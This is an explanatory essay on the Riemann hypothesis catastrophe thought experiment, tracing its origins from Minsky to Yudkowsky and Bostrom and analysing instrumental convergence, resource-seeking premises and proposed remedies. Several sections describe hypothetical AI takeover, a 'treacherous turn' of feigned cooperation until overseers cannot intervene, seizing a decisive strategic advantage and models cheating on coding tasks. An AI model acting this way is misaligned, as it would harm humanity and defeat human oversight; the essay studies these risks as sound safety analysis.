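# The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe: a thought experiment about AI and computing power

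## The story and where it came from

The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence. Researchers give a very capable AI the single task of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem. The AI works out that more computing power would improve its chances and that it could build more. It takes over factories, power stations and raw materials, and eventually turns the Earth, or in several versions the whole Solar System, into computing machinery. Everyone dies in the process, including the people who wanted the answer, because their bodies and surroundings are made of matter the AI can use, not because it is hostile to them.

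Writers usually credit the story to Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), a co-founder of the AI Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later did most to develop it. Yudkowsky used it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a nearly book-length study of how to design an AI that benefits people. Bostrom returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an example of a modest goal that could call for unlimited resources. AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026, and no such catastrophe occurred.

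### The hypothesis and the terms

A prime number is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5 or 7. Primes are irregularly spaced, but they become rarer at a predictable average rate. Near a large number *x*, roughly one number in every ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up that rate gives an estimate of how many primes lie below any given number. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 130 too high.

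In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann linked the error in the prime estimate to the zeta function. For any number *s* greater than 1, the function's value is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> and so on. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, each of which marks a point on a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and the other negative even numbers, and also at infinitely many less obvious points. Riemann conjectured that all the less obvious zeros lie on a single vertical line, which crosses the horizontal axis at 1/2. The conjecture also concerns how evenly the primes are spread, because it is true exactly when the error in the prime estimate never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, which is 1,000 when *x* is one million.

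The story needs little of this mathematics, only a harmless question with a definite answer that might take a great deal of computing to find.

It also relies on the distinction between a *final goal*, which an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal*, which the agent pursues only to serve a final goal. In 2001 Yudkowsky called them "supergoals" and "subgoals", and gave the example of a person who puts a dry sponge in water only to get a wet sponge, and who probably wants the wet sponge for some further purpose. Instrumental goals depend on the agent's beliefs about what will serve its final goals. In the story, settling the hypothesis is the final goal and acquiring computers is instrumental, so an AI that came to believe extra hardware was useless would have no further reason to collect it.

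*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to share some instrumental goals. Bostrom's human example is filing a tax return. Hardly anyone values doing it, but people with all sorts of aims do it because the trouble from not filing would interfere with nearly any aim. For an AI, the usual candidates are acquiring resources, staying in operation, improving its own abilities and keeping its final goal unchanged. The claim does not imply that every AI would seize a planet, since that also requires the ability to do so and a plan in which seizing it is worthwhile.

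*Computronium* is hypothetical matter arranged to compute as efficiently as physics allows. Nobody knows what it would look like, but Yudkowsky gave a deliberately low estimate of its performance, using figures from *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. A one-kilogram computer built from microscopic diamond-like rods would draw 100 kilowatts and perform about 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, compared with perhaps 10<sup>17</sup> for a human brain. The Sun's entire output, about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, would power less than 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> kilograms of these machines, or about a twentieth of the mass of the Moon, so an AI limited to this design would run short of energy long before matter. It would have more than enough material on Earth, and its main reason to expand into the Solar System would be to collect sunlight.

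### What connects the story to Minsky

Minsky was writing about related dangers by 1984, in his afterword to an edition of Vernor Vinge's *True Names* with that copyright date. The book is a science-fiction story set largely in a computer network. In the "Society of Mind" version of the afterword (1984), Minsky predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step. They would instead express their wishes, and large "intention-understanding programs" would work out the code.

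Minsky saw several risks in this. People would be leaving the choice of means to a servant, and the more methods the servant could use, the greater the chance of an accident that nobody noticed until it was too late. He compared this to old tales of wishes gone wrong, such as the Sorcerer's Apprentice and W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*. People also deceive themselves about what they want, so a sensible first request to a genie might be to ask what one's greatest wish is. Minsky thought the gravest risk would come from goal-seeking programs that could increase their own powers, because slight carelessness in their design could lead them to put their goals ahead of human ones.

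The piece already contains much of the later story, above all the worry about letting a powerful servant choose how to achieve a goal. But it doesn't mention the Riemann hypothesis or a machine that turns its surroundings into computers. The fictional machines Minsky listed, including HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the robots of Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, override people to complete a mission or to protect them, not to get more hardware.

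The conversion of matter into computers does appear in a conversation with Minsky from around 1990, which Drexler (2015) recalled in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*. Minsky, who was then chairing Drexler's doctoral committee, was discussing hierarchies of goals with him. He remarked that for an infant, the enormous task of learning a language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. In the same way, turning the resources of the universe into computers could be a subgoal of a machine trying to play perfect chess. Together, the examples show that the size of a goal doesn't limit the size of its subgoals, which is easy to miss in the Riemann version.

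Chess illustrates this well because we already know a method for playing it perfectly. A program would follow every line of play to its end, and only a lack of computing power prevents this. There are very roughly 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions. If one of the one-kilogram computers described above examined a new position with every operation, it would need about three million billion years to get through them all.

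Drexler wrote this down some 25 years after the event. In a later talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he again dated his discussions of AI safety with Minsky to around 1990, and added that Minsky had told him to write the ideas up. The talk supports the date, but it is also Drexler's own account.

The Riemann hypothesis first appears in the recorded story in June 2001, when Yudkowsky defined the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky wrote, "As I recall, I first heard this version" from Minsky, in slightly different words. The entry gives no date or place, and "this version" suggests that Yudkowsky knew of others. Elsewhere, the study presents the scenario as an objection a sceptic might raise to a proposed definition of friendly behaviour, which suggests that Yudkowsky expected at least some readers to find it familiar. The glossary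 entry also mentions a related novel, James P. Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979).

Bostrom used a similar case in a 2002 paper, "Existential Risks". People tell a superintelligent machine to solve an unspecified mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the Solar System into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom presented this as an example of mistakenly raising a subgoal to a supergoal, terms that Yudkowsky had used the year before.

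The credit to Minsky reached a much larger audience in 2003, through the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In a section on the ethics and risks of AI, they wrote that Minsky "once suggested" that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the resources of Earth to build more powerful supercomputers. They cited no source for the remark and did not say when he made it. The third edition, published in 2010, kept the remark. Bostrom cites that edition when he credits Minsky in a note in *Superintelligence* (2014), so his credit adds no independent evidence.

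The same goes for the wiki entries where many readers now first encounter the story. The entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, states that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky. Its wording follows Yudkowsky's glossary almost phrase for phrase, and it refers readers to *Creating Friendly AI* for more.

No known text by Minsky contains the story, so the attribution rests on other people's reports. Yudkowsky and Drexler each recalled getting the idea from Minsky, though with different examples, so Minsky probably did talk about machines converting the world into computers for an intellectual task. The evidence that he chose the Riemann hypothesis as the task is weaker. It consists of Yudkowsky's hedged recollection and one unsourced sentence by Russell and Norvig, who may have heard the remark themselves or picked it up from somebody else. Their wording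 differs enough from Yudkowsky's that they probably did not copy it from *Creating Friendly AI*.

### How the versions differ

| Version | The task | What the machine takes | What it builds | Who dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky around 1990, as Drexler recalled | Play perfect chess | The resources of the universe | Computers | Not stated |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Solve the Riemann hypothesis | The Solar System; in one glossary entry, all matter in the Universe | Computronium | Humanity |
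| Bostrom, 2002 | Solve an unnamed mathematical problem | The Solar System | A giant calculating device | The person who asked |
| Russell and Norvig, 2003 | Solve the Riemann hypothesis | All the resources of Earth | More powerful supercomputers | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Evaluate the Riemann hypothesis | The Solar System | Computronium | Whoever once cared about the answer |

Russell and Norvig's version is the most restrained. Their machine stays on Earth and builds a kind of computer that already exists, and they leave the reader to infer what would happen to people once no resources were left for them. This version assumes less about future technology than the ones with computronium, which require an AI that can rebuild matter on an astronomical scale. Yudkowsky remembered Minsky's phrasing as slightly different from his own, so the textbook may be closer to what Minsky said, but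 nothing confirms this.

The verb used for the AI's goal also matters. Yudkowsky's AI has to "solve" the hypothesis, and the edit history of LessWrong's entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* shows an editor replacing "solve" with "prove". An AI told to prove a false statement could search for ever, and a reader might then blame the disaster on a badly worded request. Bostrom's 2014 wording avoids this objection because his AI has to evaluate the hypothesis, which it could do with either a proof or a disproof.

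The story has a better-known companion in the paperclip maximizer, an AI that turns the world into paperclips because its final goal is to make as many as possible. Yudkowsky mentioned the idea on a mailing list in March 2003, and Bostrom published a version the same year. Both stories illustrate instrumental convergence, since AIs with very different final goals end up competing with people for the same matter and energy. They differ in where the harm comes from. In the paperclip story, some of it comes from the factories and some from the paperclips themselves, which pile up far beyond anyone's needs, so a reader could easily blame the designers for asking for the wrong thing. In the Riemann story, the designers asked for a proof or disproof, which would be harmless, and all the harm comes from the machinery the AI builds to find it.

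## Whether a clever machine would know better

An AI able to rebuild the Solar System could presumably work out that nobody wanted it rebuilt. Yudkowsky made this point in 2001 in *Creating Friendly AI*, whose few passages on the catastrophe mostly argue against expecting it. "Friendly AI" was his term for a system that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it becomes far more capable than they are.

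Yudkowsky argued that when a sceptic uses the story against a short definition of friendly behaviour, it shocks people only because they and the sceptic already know that killing humanity for a proof is unfriendly. People make that judgement using complicated mental machinery that no short definition captures. If designers could build an AI that fully understood this machinery, they might not need to compromise on what they asked of it. They would then have to build a mind that judges requests as people do, which is much harder than wording a request carefully.

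### How a friendly AI could make the mistake

Yudkowsky called this error a *subgoal stomp*, in which an agent pursues a means in a way that destroys the end it was meant to serve. He compared it to putting on your shoes before your socks. A friendly AI would look for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only because somebody had asked for one and it wanted to serve people. Turning the Solar System into computers would defeat that purpose, and would probably kill the person waiting for the proof.

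An AI that compared the plan with its purpose would see the conflict, so the catastrophe can happen only if something prevents that comparison. The AI might devote too little computing power to working out the consequences, or know too little about people to realise that they would mind.

To address the lack of attention, Yudkowsky proposed a test that takes little computation and identifies which actions deserve a closer look. People apply such tests without effort, thinking harder before dropping a refrigerator from a third-storey window than before opening a bottle of Coke. An AI could check how many grams of matter a plan would affect and examine the consequences more thoroughly when the number was large, as it would be for a plan to dismantle a planet. To save computing power, it could run the check once on the finished plan instead of on every alternative it considered.

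The test could fail if the AI never considered the plan as a whole. Yudkowsky called this "autonomic blindness", where a million small decisions add up to a huge change but none is large enough to attract scrutiny. In the Riemann story, the AI might keep ordering one more server or power station without ever deciding to convert the Earth. Yudkowsky expected designers to solve this problem before any AI could harm a single person, but he advised against relying on that.

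He also thought that greater intelligence would make such mistakes rarer. An AI intelligent enough to convert the Solar System would be intelligent enough to notice that doing so was unfriendly. If it doubted its own judgement, it could put off a dangerous action for years while its software or hardware improved, whereas people often have to take risks to keep up with other people.

Finally, Yudkowsky expected researchers to see about a hundred innocent mistakes before one that affected the AI's friendliness, and dozens of obvious disasters in its goals before one that escaped their notice. If subgoal stomps were a serious problem, many harmless ones would turn up in laboratories first, so "we won't be blindsided" by a Riemann hypothesis catastrophe. These figures were guesses, and he described how the prediction could fail. In his "Nightmare Scenario", a young AI that can modify itself makes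 an error that wrecks its whole goal system when it is not yet clever enough to find the error but is already clever enough to hide it from the programmers.

Most of this reassurance depends on the AI having the right final goal. An AI judges a plan by its own goals, so learning that the plan would kill everyone gives it a reason to stop only if those goals include keeping people alive.

### An AI that wants only the proof

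The catastrophe could also happen without any mistake by the AI if its designers made solving the Riemann hypothesis its final goal, and perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky thought this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" on their part. The designers want the proof for further reasons, which the AI would lack. It would not know that the answer is useful only if someone is there to receive it, or that nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people, roughly the world's population at the time.

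Yudkowsky saw a subtler version of the same error among people who worried about controlling AI. They wanted to give it absolute commands because they saw any sensitivity to context as a loophole. He thought this made matters worse, since the context includes the purpose of the command, and an AI that ignores context is no more likely to do what the speaker meant.

To explain why such an AI would want the Solar System, he starts with a simple model of choice. The AI scores an outcome by multiplying each final goal's weight by how fully the outcome meets that goal, then adding up the results. It scores an action by averaging the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest score.

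Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI has a 99.90% chance of finding a proof with the computers it already has, and a 99.91% chance if it converts the Solar System. If the proof is its only goal, with a weight of 1, conversion scores higher, at 0.9991 to 0.9990. If the survival of humanity is a second goal with a weight of 0.001, leaving the Solar System alone scores 1.0000, while conversion still scores 0.9991 because it kills everyone. Yudkowsky made the same point without numbers, arguing that the gain from total conversion might be tiny, but the AI would still choose it unless its goals gave some weight to what was already there.

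The study calls instrumental convergence "convergent subgoals", and its list of them includes converting human bodies into computronium. Some of the others are useful, such as curiosity and an interest in self-improvement, which a friendly AI would develop without anyone having to add them. Yudkowsky denied that convergence was a "killer problem" for friendly AI, because being common does not make a subgoal stronger. An AI whose final goal was to shut itself down would not develop the usual interest in survival, and one that cared about people would not use their bodies for hardware. But convergence did make the consequences of failure very severe, and for Yudkowsky it was the main reason to make sure that the first superintelligent AI was friendly.

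### What Yudkowsky has said since

Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, including *Creating Friendly AI*. On his personal website, he asks readers to treat that work as written by a different person with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." He doesn't single out any of the arguments in *Creating Friendly AI*. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *cfai doc in siai faq*, calls the study obsolete and says that Yudkowsky's later idea of coherent extrapolated volition had largely replaced it. Under that idea, an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

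Yudkowsky explained his change of mind in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). In 2001 he had accepted that making an AI friendly was a real problem, but he "didn't emotionally believe in the possibility of failure". He compared himself to a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt because a fatal crash seems unreal. That changed in late 2002, when he looked back at AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done.

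Yudkowsky reversed himself most clearly on whether laboratory tests would give warning. In *Context disaster*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, he argued that researchers may learn little about a stronger AI from a weak one's good behaviour. The entry uses *U* for the AI's own measure of success and *V* for what people actually value. A weak AI has few options, and the one that scores best on *U* may also be good for *V*. A more capable AI has more options, and the best of them for *U* may be terrible for *V*, even though *U* has not changed.

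The Riemann story fits this pattern. An AI limited to a fixed set of computers can make progress only by doing mathematics, so it looks like an ideal research assistant. Once it can build its own factories, building more hardware becomes the better option. Earlier tests would have found no mistake, because it had made none. An AI that understood its programmers might also behave well on purpose until they could no longer stop it, which the entry calls a "treacherous turn".

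In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They accept that weaker systems have already produced warnings, such as models that cheated on coding tasks, but they think people have mostly ignored them. They contrast this with NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and correct them. AI developers usually retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

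Yudkowsky was right in 2001 that small failures would appear in laboratories, but he no longer expects them to be enough to prevent a large one.

He is also much less confident that designers can give an AI the right goals. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the same supplement, he and Soares call caring about people in the right way a narrow target. They argue that giving an AI some humanlike values is different from giving it the full set with a low weight. In the example above, a weight of 0.001 on humanity's survival was enough to save everyone, but only because the AI meant the same thing by "survival" as people do. An AI that valued something close to survival might keep a few frozen embryos and convert everything else.

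### Would understanding be enough?

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejected takeover scenarios on more general grounds in 2014. *Superintelligence 12*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter on catastrophic failures, quotes Pinker's argument at length. He thought that such scenarios project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and it doesn't supply the goal. Some humans crave domination because natural selection shaped them that way, but an AI would have no such history. He suggested that AI might just as well develop along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocents or dominate civilisation.

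Pinker's argument is a good reply to stories about machines that rebel out of ambition, but the Riemann AI doesn't have to want power for its own sake. A friendly AI that overlooked the consequences of its plan would kill people by accident, and an AI that wanted only the proof would kill them because it needed the matter. Pinker's main premise, that intelligence doesn't supply goals, even supports the worry about the second AI, because it implies that intelligence doesn't supply concern for people either.

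The computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised a different objection in a dispute with Yudkowsky over an AI trained to produce smiling faces. Yudkowsky had suggested that it might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. Hibbard replied that this AI was supposedly intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. He later found a related fault in his own 2001 proposal to reward an AI for people's long-term satisfaction. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, he acknowledged that the AI could increase its reward by altering people to make them easier to satisfy.

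Richard Loosemore (2014), in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, developed Hibbard's objection into a general argument. His main example was an AI that tries to make people happy by forcing everyone onto a dopamine drip. He argued that a superintelligent AI would know that its reasoning can go wrong, that its concepts are imprecise and that its programmers may have made errors. When the programmers protested, it would have overwhelming evidence that the plan was one of those errors. To carry on, it would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He doubted that an AI with this contradiction could become superintelligent, since it would presumably have ignored inconvenient evidence throughout its development.

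Loosemore proposed adding checking code that would intervene whenever a plan seemed to conflict with the programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had already agreed that such a check was a very good idea, but worried that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why an AI that had to consult the programmers before acting would rewire them first. His reply is fair if the check is a rule about what the AI may do, but weaker if the AI's goal is to maximise the programmers' approval, because rewiring them would then be one way to increase it.

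Bostrom answered in *Superintelligence* that the AI may understand perfectly well what its programmers meant. *Superintelligence 12* summarises his argument using an AI with the goal of making people smile. The AI wants people to smile, not to do what its programmers had in mind when they wrote the goal. It would care about their intentions only as a means to its own goal. For example, it might study those intentions in order to seem cooperative until it had a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority over all rivals to get its way without being stopped.

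Loosemore did not discuss the Riemann hypothesis, but his argument works well against an AI that wants to serve people and has misjudged how. Such an AI has good reason to listen to the programmers' protests, because they are evidence that it has made a mistake. An AI that wants only the proof has not misread its goal, and extra computers may improve its chances. The protests are evidence that the programmers chose the wrong goal, but by the AI's own standards that is no reason to change course. Loosemore's checking code could still restrain it if the designers had made the code take the programmers' intentions into account. That would change what the AI wants or is allowed to do, and superior intelligence would not bring about that change by itself.

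### What language models change

Loosemore was broadly right to expect general AI to work more like a neural network, weighing many pieces of context at once, than like a system of rigid logical rules. Today's language models are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and developers then train them to respond helpfully. A model asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis treats this as one request among many and uses a good deal of unstated context to interpret it. In this respect it resembles Yudkowsky's friendly AI, which pursues the proof only because somebody asked for it. Developers do not make proving a single theorem the model's only purpose.

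This makes it much less plausible that an advanced AI would destroy the world because it failed to realise that anyone would object. It also eases an old practical problem for designers, who seemed to need to specify an AI's goals before it could understand human intentions well enough to be told to follow them. Language models learn a great deal about what people mean before they are trained to be helpful, and that training can build on what they know.

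The goals a model learns from training are less certain. Developers reward behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model might learn to do what users mean, or to do whatever earns a high mark. In 2025, the host of the Clearer Thinking podcast asked Soares why the helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude should not give people hope, and Soares answered with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it gave them desires that only roughly served that end, and people later invented contraception.

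The analogy is imperfect because evolution had no foresight, while developers can choose the training data, examine the results and try again. That control gives some reason to expect a closer match between what they reward and the goals a model develops. But no model has yet had the option of turning a planet into computers, so developers can't observe what one would do with it.

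## Why a question with one answer could call for unlimited computing power

An AI that cares only about the Riemann hypothesis might not stop, even though one proof or disproof would settle the question. The best-known argument for this comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The risk is less obvious here than with a request for as many paperclips as possible, which has no natural end.

Bostrom called the outcome *infrastructure profusion*. An agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal, and ruins humanity's future as a side effect. His first example is an AI that wants only a strong reward signal and has seized control of that signal. It would still want to protect the signal, rather than lose interest in the world as a heroin addict does. It could always build another backup system, and if it ran out of ideas, it could build more computers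 to search for new ones.

The Riemann AI gets only a few lines in the book, and Bostrom worked out most of the reasoning with paperclips. Applied to the hypothesis, his argument has six premises:

1. The AI maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted score in Yudkowsky's model of choice.
2. Its only final goal is a correct answer.
3. It is never wholly certain that it has one.
4. More computing power always lowers its doubt a little.
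5. Nothing in its goal counts the cost of getting that power.
6. Nobody can stop it.

If all six are true, carrying on always scores higher than stopping, so the AI keeps building for as long as it can reach more matter and energy.

Whether the first premise holds depends on how the AI is designed. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, one reader objected that people don't maximise anything but settle for a good enough answer and move on to the next problem, and that a sensibly designed mind would do the same. Another reader replied that human minds are the messy product of natural selection, and that somebody writing a mind from scratch could give it one thing to maximise. Both may be right, in which case Bostrom's argument is a warning about AIs built to maximise something rather than a forecast about all AIs.

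The second premise has to stay true throughout a construction project that might last for years. Bostrom expected an AI to protect its final goal because its future self is more likely to achieve a goal it still has. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require this. If they are right, the AI could abandon the goal of resolving the Riemann hypothesis halfway through without being irrational, although that is no reason to expect it to.

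### Can the AI be certain of a proof?

Bostrom supports the third premise by arguing that success is a fact about the world, and the AI has only fallible evidence about the world. An AI that believes it has made a million paperclips might have miscounted or have false memories of making them.

A valid proof leaves no room for doubt, but the AI has to trust whatever checked that the proof is valid. A memory fault, a bug in the checking program or a mistake in translating the hypothesis into formal language could let a bad proof through. The chance may be tiny, but a careful reasoner would not set it to exactly zero.

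The fourth premise is harder to defend. Running the same check on a thousand computers guards against random faults, but a bug in the checking program would affect all of them. The AI could use extra hardware to write and run new checkers built on different principles, which would help for a while. Eventually the remaining doubt might be one that no amount of computing could reduce, such as a flaw in the reasoning the AI uses to judge all its checks. A larger system also has more parts that can fail. Bostrom would answer that the AI can always use more computing power to look for mistakes it has overlooked, and that any improvement, however small, is enough. That is plausible for a long run of improvements, but he assumes, without showing, that the run never ends.

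### What a small cost would change

A simple example shows how much the argument depends on the fifth premise. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the AI and anything else is worth 0. The AI already has an answer with a one in a million chance of being wrong, and each tenfold increase in computing power halves that chance. The first increase adds 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> to the AI's expected utility, the second 2.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>, and the *n*th 10<sup>−6</sup>/2<sup>*n*</sup>. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so an AI that pays nothing for hardware never stops adding computing power.

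If each increase in computing power also carries a penalty, measured in the same units as the gain, the AI continues only while the next gain is larger than the next penalty. The table shows where it stops if it starts with one of the one-kilogram, 100-kilowatt computers that Yudkowsky took from Drexler's book.

| Cost of each tenfold increase | Increases before it stops | Computers at the end | Power needed |
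|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>−7</sup> | 3 | 1,000 | 100 megawatts |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> at first, then ten times more each time | 5 | 100,000 | 10 gigawatts |
| 10<sup>−12</sup> | 19 | 10<sup>19</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> watts |
| None | It never stops | No limit | No limit |

At the highest cost, the AI stops when its power demand matches that of a large data centre. A flat cost of 10<sup>−12</sup> also makes it stop, but only at 10<sup>24</sup> watts, which is nearly six million times the sunlight that reaches Earth and too late for anyone living there. A flat cost is also unrealistically low for later increases, since the nineteenth requires 10<sup>18</sup> times as much new hardware as the first. If the cost starts at the same level but grows in line with the hardware, the AI stops after five increases, at about the output of ten large power stations. Almost any cost therefore limits the computing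 power the AI seeks, but the cost has to be large enough to stop it before it harms people.

Bostrom expected that gathering resources would take far less effort as technology improved. An AI that could build a self-reproducing space probe would need to build only the first one, and its copies would then gather resources across much of the observable universe. Even a marginal gain could then be worth the effort. He accepted that an agent without such technology might find it wasteful to pursue more resources.

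The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to this kind of reasoning in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). A drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that a superintelligent AI will face only minor drawbacks means assuming something about its desires. The Riemann story makes that assumption by stipulating that the AI wants only the answer. The AI therefore has no reason to avoid using up a planet unless doing so puts the answer at risk.

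### Before and after the answer

The sixth premise deals with risk. If people could switch the AI off for trying to seize a power station, the attempt would be risky even for an AI that cared only about the hypothesis. Bostrom removed this risk by giving the AI a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that fines and laws can restrain a powerful organisation only while there is a balance of power, and that they would not restrain an agent that had become more powerful than all its rivals.

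*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, collected several researchers' reasons for doubting that a single AI could get so far ahead. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills with no single way to improve them all, so one project could not outpace the whole world. Katja Grace, who wrote *Superintelligence 12*, found surprisingly little evidence of a strong link between a technology's funding and its later rate of progress. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has since become much more worried about AI, suggested that growing complexity might block further gains in machine intelligence. Their doubts were about whether an AI would ever gain a decisive advantage and did not address what it would do with one.

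Without that advantage, the AI's willingness to take risks depends heavily on whether it has found an answer yet. Suppose it has a 10% chance of settling the hypothesis with the computers it has, and a 90% chance if it seizes many more. If a failed seizure would leave it with no chance at all, trying is worthwhile whenever the odds of the seizure succeeding are better than one in nine, because a ninth of 90% is 10%, so the AI would accept a risk of failure of almost 89%.

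Once the AI is 99.9999% certain of its answer, seizing the Solar System could add at most one in a million to its expected utility, so it has reason not to try if trying carries a larger risk of losing the answer. An AI that people might still stop is therefore much more dangerous while it is searching for an answer than while it is rechecking one, although Bostrom's argument about doubt is mainly about rechecking.

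Bostrom used the same effect in a scheme for controlling an AI through rewards. The AI would value a series of secret codes and get 99% of its maximum utility from the first, 99% of the remainder from the second, and so on. If rebelling carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next code and cooperating carried less than a 1% risk, the AI would always cooperate. He thought the scheme could fail because the AI might not trust people to hand over the codes. They could change their minds or die, and the AI might judge that risk to be greater than the risk of trying to seize the codes.

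He also pointed out that an AI might be unable to rule out living in a computer simulation, where somebody could be rewarding good behaviour. This would matter little to an AI that wanted endless paperclips, since a simulated world would offer it few real ones. An AI with a modest goal might take the possibility seriously and hold back even if nobody could actually stop it. If the Riemann AI had only a one-in-a-million doubt left, even a faint suspicion that misbehaving would deprive it of the answer could be enough to restrain it.

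### The paperclip remedies

Bostrom considered four ways of making a goal more modest, and found a fault in each.

An AI asked for at least a million paperclips, instead of as many as possible, would still go on making more if it were never quite sure it had made a million, because extra paperclips don't count against the goal and slightly raise the chance that it has been met. The same change wouldn't help with the Riemann hypothesis, because asking for a proof or disproof already means asking for at least one. The AI could go on producing new proofs in case the earlier ones were wrong.

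If an AI is asked for exactly a million paperclips, making extra ones is counterproductive, but it could still keep recounting the ones it had and inspecting each for defects. It could also build computronium to think harder about how it might have failed. This version is the closest match to proving a theorem, because an AI that needs only one proof could still keep checking every line of it indefinitely.

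Asking for a range, such as 999,000 to 1,001,000 paperclips, gives the AI a wider target. Bostrom replied that the AI still couldn't be certain it had hit the target, so counting would score higher than stopping. Mathematics has no close equivalent to a range, since a nearly valid proof is not a proof. The designers could accept an answer with small, repairable gaps, but the AI again couldn't be certain that the gaps were small enough.

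The fourth remedy changes how the AI chooses a plan but keeps its goal the same. The AI accepts the first plan it finds with at least a 95% chance of success, rather than looking for the best one. This is satisficing in the strict sense, and it removes the endless pursuit of tiny gains. Bostrom objected that nothing guarantees the AI will choose a modest plan. If the first plan it finds is the one that maximises its chance of success, that plan also meets the 95% threshold, and the AI has no reason to look for another.

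His objection shows only that the remedy could fail. Seizing a galaxy to make paperclips is an elaborate plan, and an AI that considered simple plans first would probably settle on building a factory long before it got that far. A hard mathematical problem is a worse case because there may be no modest plan that meets the threshold. With the figures used above, any threshold between 10% and 90% would rule out using only the existing computers and leave seizing more as the acceptable option. The designers would have to let the AI give up or set the threshold low enough to allow a sensible attempt.

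The philosopher John Danaher reviewed these replies in a 2014 article for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, and could not decide what to make of them. He thought Bostrom seemed to treat the danger as significant no matter how far-fetched the possibility behind it. Danaher thought that might even be right, since it is hard to know what counts as far-fetched for a superintelligent AI. For the first three remedies, though, Bostrom's argument follows from the premises without relying on anything far-fetched, and a small downside is enough to block it.

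### Goals that come to an end

In 2001, Yudkowsky described a "once-off goal" as one that, once met, no later event can undo. He argued that an AI that had met such a goal would have no further use for its own existence, and that every action would then be equally pointless. He guessed that the AI would stop acting, fix on a leftover subgoal or act at random. Settling the Riemann hypothesis looks like a once-off goal, because a theorem stays proved.

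The third premise is a strong reply to this. The AI can't be sure it has met the goal, and the unlikely case in which it has failed is the only one where its actions still matter. A one-off goal could even make the AI more reckless. If nobody can take away an answer it has already delivered, a failed attempt to seize the Solar System loses it nothing in the cases where the answer was right. Once it had run out of easier checks, an attempt with a 99% chance of failure would still be worth making.

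Designers could close this gap by counting only the first answer. Bostrom suggested something similar for an "oracle", a superintelligent system that only answers questions. Its programmers would load one question, limit it to a fixed number of computational steps and designated resources, and have it shut down once it answered. They would reset it before asking another question. An AI whose goal counts only the first answer has no reason to recheck that answer after delivering it, because it can no longer correct a mistake. The limits on steps and resources also restrain the AI during the search, when it has the most to gain from exceeding them.

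But the limits have to mean the same thing to the AI as to its designers. Bostrom worried that an AI might change its picture of the world so much that "designated resources" no longer referred to anything, much as chemists gave up phlogiston, the substance they once thought burning released.

Short time horizons also make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive, according to *Superintelligence 12*. Gallow gives the example of an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this AI to stop to hoard resources or rearrange your atoms, because that would delay the milk.

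The Riemann AI's goal could be set so that the answer loses 1% of its value with each day of delay and only the first answer counts. Once the AI had an answer, nine seconds of further checking would reduce the answer's value by more than the one in a million that checking could add. Before it had an answer, it would accept a delay of about seven months to raise its chance of success from 10% to 90%. A strict deadline of one day would probably leave no time to build factories, but it might also leave too little time to solve the problem.

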